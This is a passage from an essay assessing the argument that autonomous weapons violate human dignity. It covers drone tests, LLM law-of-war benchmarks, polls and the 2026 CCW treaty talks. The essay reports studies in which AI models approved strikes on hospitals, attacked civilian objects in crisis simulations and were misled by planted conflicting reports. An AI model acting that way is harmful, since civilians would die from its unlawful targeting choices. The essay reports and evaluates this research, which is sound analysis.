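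There is at least one reported exception. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test from two years earlier. In the reported test, ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a later article in the same journal, places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and still treats it as unconfirmed. A single test does not contradict CSIS's finding if that finding covers only weapons in regular use.

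If the report is true, machines have already selected and killed people in combat. This is little evidence about distinction, though, because the instructions were to destroy everything. The people who launched the drones had in effect decided that anyone in the area was a target, so the drones didn't need to distinguish. The evidence from Ukraine shows that machines can recognize and follow military equipment, but not how often they would mistake civilians for soldiers.

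### AI judgements about the law of war

Large language models have weakened the argument from definitions, because they can apply a standard written in ordinary words without anyone first translating "civilian" into code. How well they apply it is still an open question.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military law experts wrote checklists of what the law required, and a panel of three AI models scored the answers against them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92% of the points where the law constrained its choice. Three large models that anyone can download scored between 76% and 82%.

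Small models did far worse. Li and colleagues ran three on a laptop, to imitate equipment soldiers might use in the field, and the models scored between 31% and 38.5%. They often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places. Compressing the models to run faster cut their scores to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and they still took 17 to 20 seconds on average, over the five-second limit for a tactical decision.

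The 92% is only a rough measure. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI judges using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time on average, and all three judges were also among the models being tested. Li and colleagues report no scores for human officers, so it is hard to say whether 92% is better or worse than an army could expect from its own people. Proportionality, Noel Sharkey's hard problem, is still hard for the models. Even the best sometimes misjudged it, and disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, more than any other kind.

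Even so, these results count against Sharkey's prediction. The best models gave lawful answers in most of a wide range of cases, though none has the living body that she thought morality might need. Reasoning step by step before answering raised Claude Opus 4.6's share of lawful answers to 94.5%, and newer models have come out since the tests in early 2026. But the results do not show that a model understands the value of a life, and an unlawful choice one time in twelve would be alarming in a weapon. The models also worked from written descriptions, whereas a drone has to work out from moving images that a building is a school. The models that did best run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach when its signal is jammed.

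A single answer may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves over a whole campaign. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put three older models through 90 simulated crises, each lasting many turns. All three attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models' tolerance for harm also increased during a crisis, with an index of expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall used ordinary commercial and open models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

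### Deception and human oversight

An enemy will also try to fool the weapon. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the information in their scenarios with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict instead of weighing the reports or becoming more cautious. The score covers things like timing and target choice, so it is only indirect evidence about legality.

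The field evidence is more favourable to machines. CSIS reports that recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But the software needs constant updates from the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing its methods. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of civilians in a test may do much worse once an enemy learns how it works.

Human oversight does not guarantee careful judgement either. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day during its war with Iran, which leaves little time to examine each one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that commanders may accept a machine's probabilities in place of a legal assessment. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers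 to the Vietnam War.

An American strike in Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The strike shows that a fair comparison must compare machines with the hurried and sometimes careless people who actually approve strikes. It is not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target, since humans reportedly made the final decision.

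### Casualties and the likelihood of war

In 2007, the roboticist Ronald Arkin made a well-known argument that robots could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, and that it could have better sensors, combine information faster and report abuses by others. He also argued that it would not act out of fear or anger, or force new evidence to fit existing expectations.

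Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against stored rules and a table of acceptable collateral damage. In simulations, the governor limited that damage. Noel Sharkey objected that it relied entirely on information from recognition systems that nobody had yet built. Those systems have since improved, but newer evidence weakens one of Arkin's claims. The language models that picked one report and ignored the rest made much the same mistake he expected machines to avoid.

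Even if Arkin were right about individual battles, autonomous weapons could increase the total number of deaths. A weapon that halved the deaths in each war would not reduce the total if it also doubled the number of wars. Tamburrini, whose work Sharkey reviews, therefore distinguishes the narrow consequences of autonomous weapons, such as casualties in an attack, from their wider effects on peace. He and Noel Sharkey share the campaign's fear that wars would become more frequent if they were safer for the side that starts them.

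Noel Sharkey also worries that if rival weapons react to each other faster than people can intervene, their programs may interact in ways that neither side predicted, and a small clash could escalate before anyone decided that it should. Tamburrini worries about nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Swarms of autonomous weapons that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces would threaten that ability, giving each side more reason to strike first. This could happen even if the swarms never harmed a civilian, so better target recognition would not remove the danger and might increase it.

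Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, draws partly on Zając to dispute the claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely. He argues that the United States could attack Barbados with almost no losses but does not, because war also has political, economic and moral costs. Governments that ignore those costs tend to ignore their own casualties as well, as Russia has in Ukraine. He adds that if weapons should be banned for making war safer for one's own side, so should body armour and field hospitals.

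Wood adds that some wars are worth fighting. After nineteen American servicemen died in Somalia, the United States and the UN did not intervene in Rwanda, where at least 500,000 people were murdered in about 100 days. Autonomous weapons might have made intervention politically possible. But this example also supports the objection. If nineteen deaths could keep a government out of Rwanda, then casualties do restrain some governments, and removing that restraint would also help a government that wrongly believed its war was just. Wood expects nearly all the additional wars to be humanitarian, but he gives little evidence for this.

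Wood also suggests that countries could supply autonomous weapons instead of going to war themselves. NATO countries armed Ukraine but did not send troops, for fear of escalation, and he thinks advanced autonomous weapons could help an invaded country nearly as much as foreign troops would. This depends on the invader treating the weapons like any other arms shipment, which it might not do if they were selecting which of its soldiers to kill.

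## Polls and treaty talks: whether appeals to dignity persuade

Sharkey's second question is whether saying that autonomous weapons violate human dignity helps the campaign against them. She thinks it could. The claim provokes "a strong visceral response", and people have an intuitive sense of what dignity means even though it is hard to define, so it can work as a rallying cry.

### The KAIST promise

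Sharkey's example is a promise by Sung-Chul Shin, president of the South Korean university KAIST. KAIST had partnered with the arms company Hanwha Systems on a new research centre for defence and artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2018) objected partly because Hanwha made cluster munitions and a sentry gun that the institute considered fully autonomous. Fifty-six researchers threatened a boycott. Shin replied that KAIST had no intention of developing killer robots and "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

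The paper gives the date of a *Guardian* article on the Korean university boycott as 5 April 2015, but the year is wrong. Fortune (2018) covered the boycott on 5 April 2018, and Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported four days later that it was over.

Sharkey says the promise has "a pleasing resonance". It is plainly based on the idea that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but she finds it unclear what else it rules out. She suggests that KAIST might be giving up all military research, or any research that uses AI to replace meaningful human control, or only research on weapons that break the laws of war. If an engineer there wanted to work on a drone that steers itself to a target its pilot has chosen, the first reading would forbid the project, while the other two would probably allow it.

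The episode is weak evidence that the word "dignity" persuades anyone. The researchers had asked about weapons "lacking meaningful human control", and Shin's statement repeated that phrase. His reference to dignity might have made the promise sound more serious, but the researchers may have called off the boycott because of what he promised about control.

### Which arguments suit which audience

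Sharkey also guesses, without offering evidence, which arguments would appeal to different audiences. She thinks politicians might respond best to warnings about global instability, philosophers and lawyers to the need for human judgement, and AI researchers to the limits of the technology.

The researchers' own appeals do not fit Sharkey's pattern well. The 2015 open letter was mostly about an arms race, the kind of argument she attributes to politicians, and the KAIST letter was about human control, which she attributes to philosophers and lawyers.

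The evidence fits Sharkey's guess about politicians somewhat better. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Its preamble warns of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. It also mentions ethical concerns, so the diplomats who drafted it did not rely only on arguments about instability.

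### What the polls found

Public opinion matters here partly because of the Martens clause, a passage in several treaties on the laws of war. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaties don't cover. In its 2018 report *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons conflict with both. If most people oppose the weapons, campaigners can present that as evidence of what the public conscience requires.

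In December 2018, the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 26 countries for the campaign. It explained how autonomous weapons would differ from current drones and asked respondents how they felt about using such weapons in war. Of those surveyed, 61% were opposed, 22% were in favour, and 17% were unsure. A similar Ipsos poll in 23 countries in January 2017 had found 56% opposed. A third poll, in 28 countries around the end of 2020, found about the same level of opposition as in 2018.

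Ipsos also asked opponents in the 2018 poll for their reasons and let them choose more than one. Of these opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

The most popular answer is close to the dignity objection, but it doesn't mention dignity. People might have chosen it because they thought machines cannot show mercy, or because they found the idea horrible. The poll also did not test whether people would change their minds if the machine were more accurate than a soldier.

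### What changes people's minds

Survey experiments are better suited to that question because they give different respondents different information. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two experiments with American respondents. Earlier research had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by Charli Carpenter, for example, 55% were opposed. Horowitz suspected that such surveys had asked people about the weapons "in a vacuum".

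Horowitz's respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that people should be modest in their claims about what the public thinks of a technology it has never seen. His conclusion is a problem for anyone relying on the public conscience argument.

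Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the dignity objection more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans. They examined three possible reasons for opposing autonomous weapons: the risk of accidents, uncertainty about who would be responsible for harm, and the idea that automated killing is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the autonomous weapon would make more errors than one operated by a human. They found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

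This seems to conflict with the Ipsos result, in which the moral line was the most popular reason. But people may sincerely give a moral reason and still change their minds when they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes. If so, appeals to dignity may express existing opposition better than they sustain it once the technology improves. That would count against the dignity-first strategy in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. The philosophical objection might still hold even if better machines reduced public support for it.

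None of these studies shows what would persuade a government. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans and 59% of Russians opposed the weapons, but both governments went on resisting a treaty. Officials also have to consider what their rivals are building and how many soldiers they might lose. Horowitz's experiments suggest that both considerations make ordinary people more favourable to the weapons too.

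### Dignity in public positions

By April 2018, according to Pop's post on the ICRC (2018) blog, some states in the CCW had adopted Heyns's argument about dignity. That month, the ICRC published a report on ethics that listed the loss of human dignity, human agency and moral responsibility as core concerns.

The ICRC was more specific in its formal position, published in 2021. It asks states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and to ban using autonomous weapons against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. It justifies the ban on targeting people by appealing to ethical concerns about "safeguarding humanity" and to the legal protection of civilians and of soldiers who can no longer fight.

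Human Rights Watch also uses dignity as one argument among several. Its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* treats dignity as one of six rights or principles that the weapons threaten; the others include life, privacy and non-discrimination. Before the November 2026 conference, it emphasized in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technologies.

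The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has made "digital dehumanisation" one of its main themes. It uses the phrase for technology that reduces people's value, and presents human control as the remedy. It seeks new international law to ensure human control over the use of force.

The Vatican connects the two ideas most explicitly. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over AI. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He also calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

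Shorter appeals tend to use simpler language. In August, The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". During the November conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control. Both appeals can express the dignity objection without anyone having to define dignity.

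### The text of September 2026

Dignity has been less prominent in what states have agreed. The eleven guiding principles that the CCW states endorsed in 2019 do not mention it. The closest is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

In 2023, the same states asked their expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating based on this draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

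The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The next day, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as defining the weapons and as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

The agreement required concessions. Tan (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation into the last day of talks. American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethical considerations into account, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the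 changes.

The deleted clause on ethical considerations would have given states an obvious place to raise dignity. Its removal probably left the dignity objection with less support in the text, though dignity itself is not among the reported deletions.

American diplomats may have objected because they wanted to avoid international commitments that their own government was about to drop, rather than because they opposed the safeguards themselves. Tan notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained similar provisions, including a reliance on human judgement. But President Trump had ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not published the new version by late September.

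In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the final report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations. By the end of October, Stop Killer Robots was also reporting that 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Such resolutions are not binding and need only a majority, whereas the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

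### The November Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. By midweek, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

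The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters, reported before the conference that leading military powers, including these three, considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United States wanted a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement. Russia had not published its position, but diplomats expected it to obstruct the talks.

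Russia began by blocking the agenda. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency whom Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes, the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak, and the states had to conduct the whole week's business informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then became weaker. He favours binding rules, but his account of the wording is detailed:

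- The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- After further concessions, the draft referred to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it proposed to negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
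- By 3:30, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The states therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

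Sharkey's preferred objection is that machines cannot obey the laws of war. A government opposed to a treaty can reply that those laws would then already forbid using the machines, so no treaty is necessary. The dignity objection avoids this reply because it does not depend on existing law. Sharkey could answer that a treaty would still help by settling disputes about what the law requires and by stopping armies from building weapons they would be tempted to use. States banned antipersonnel mines by treaty, for example, even though the law already required armies to distinguish civilians from combatants.

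Neither argument would likely have changed the outcome. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A diplomat without such instructions could not have agreed even if someone had convinced him.

### Human control as common ground

Perišić suggested in 2025 that meaningful human control could provide common ground. People can support it for different reasons without agreeing on which is best. Someone concerned with dignity wants a person to decide whether to kill, a lawyer wants a commander who can judge proportionality and answer for mistakes, and a strategist wants someone able to stop two weapons from reacting to each other.

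Control can also be defined more specifically than dignity. In 2021 the ICRC recommended limits on what a weapon may target, how long it may operate, and over how large an area. Diplomats can bargain over hours and square kilometres much more easily than over what respect for a person requires. But unless a treaty includes such details, "meaningful human control" could become as vague as Shin's promise about dignity.

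So far, this common ground seems to extend mainly to states that already want binding rules. In September, American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed provisions that included human review of targets, which is among the most basic forms of control. Rauf thinks the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to negotiate outside the CCW if it remains blocked, as others did in the Oslo Process that produced the ban on cluster munitions. They could then agree on a definition of control without American or Russian consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
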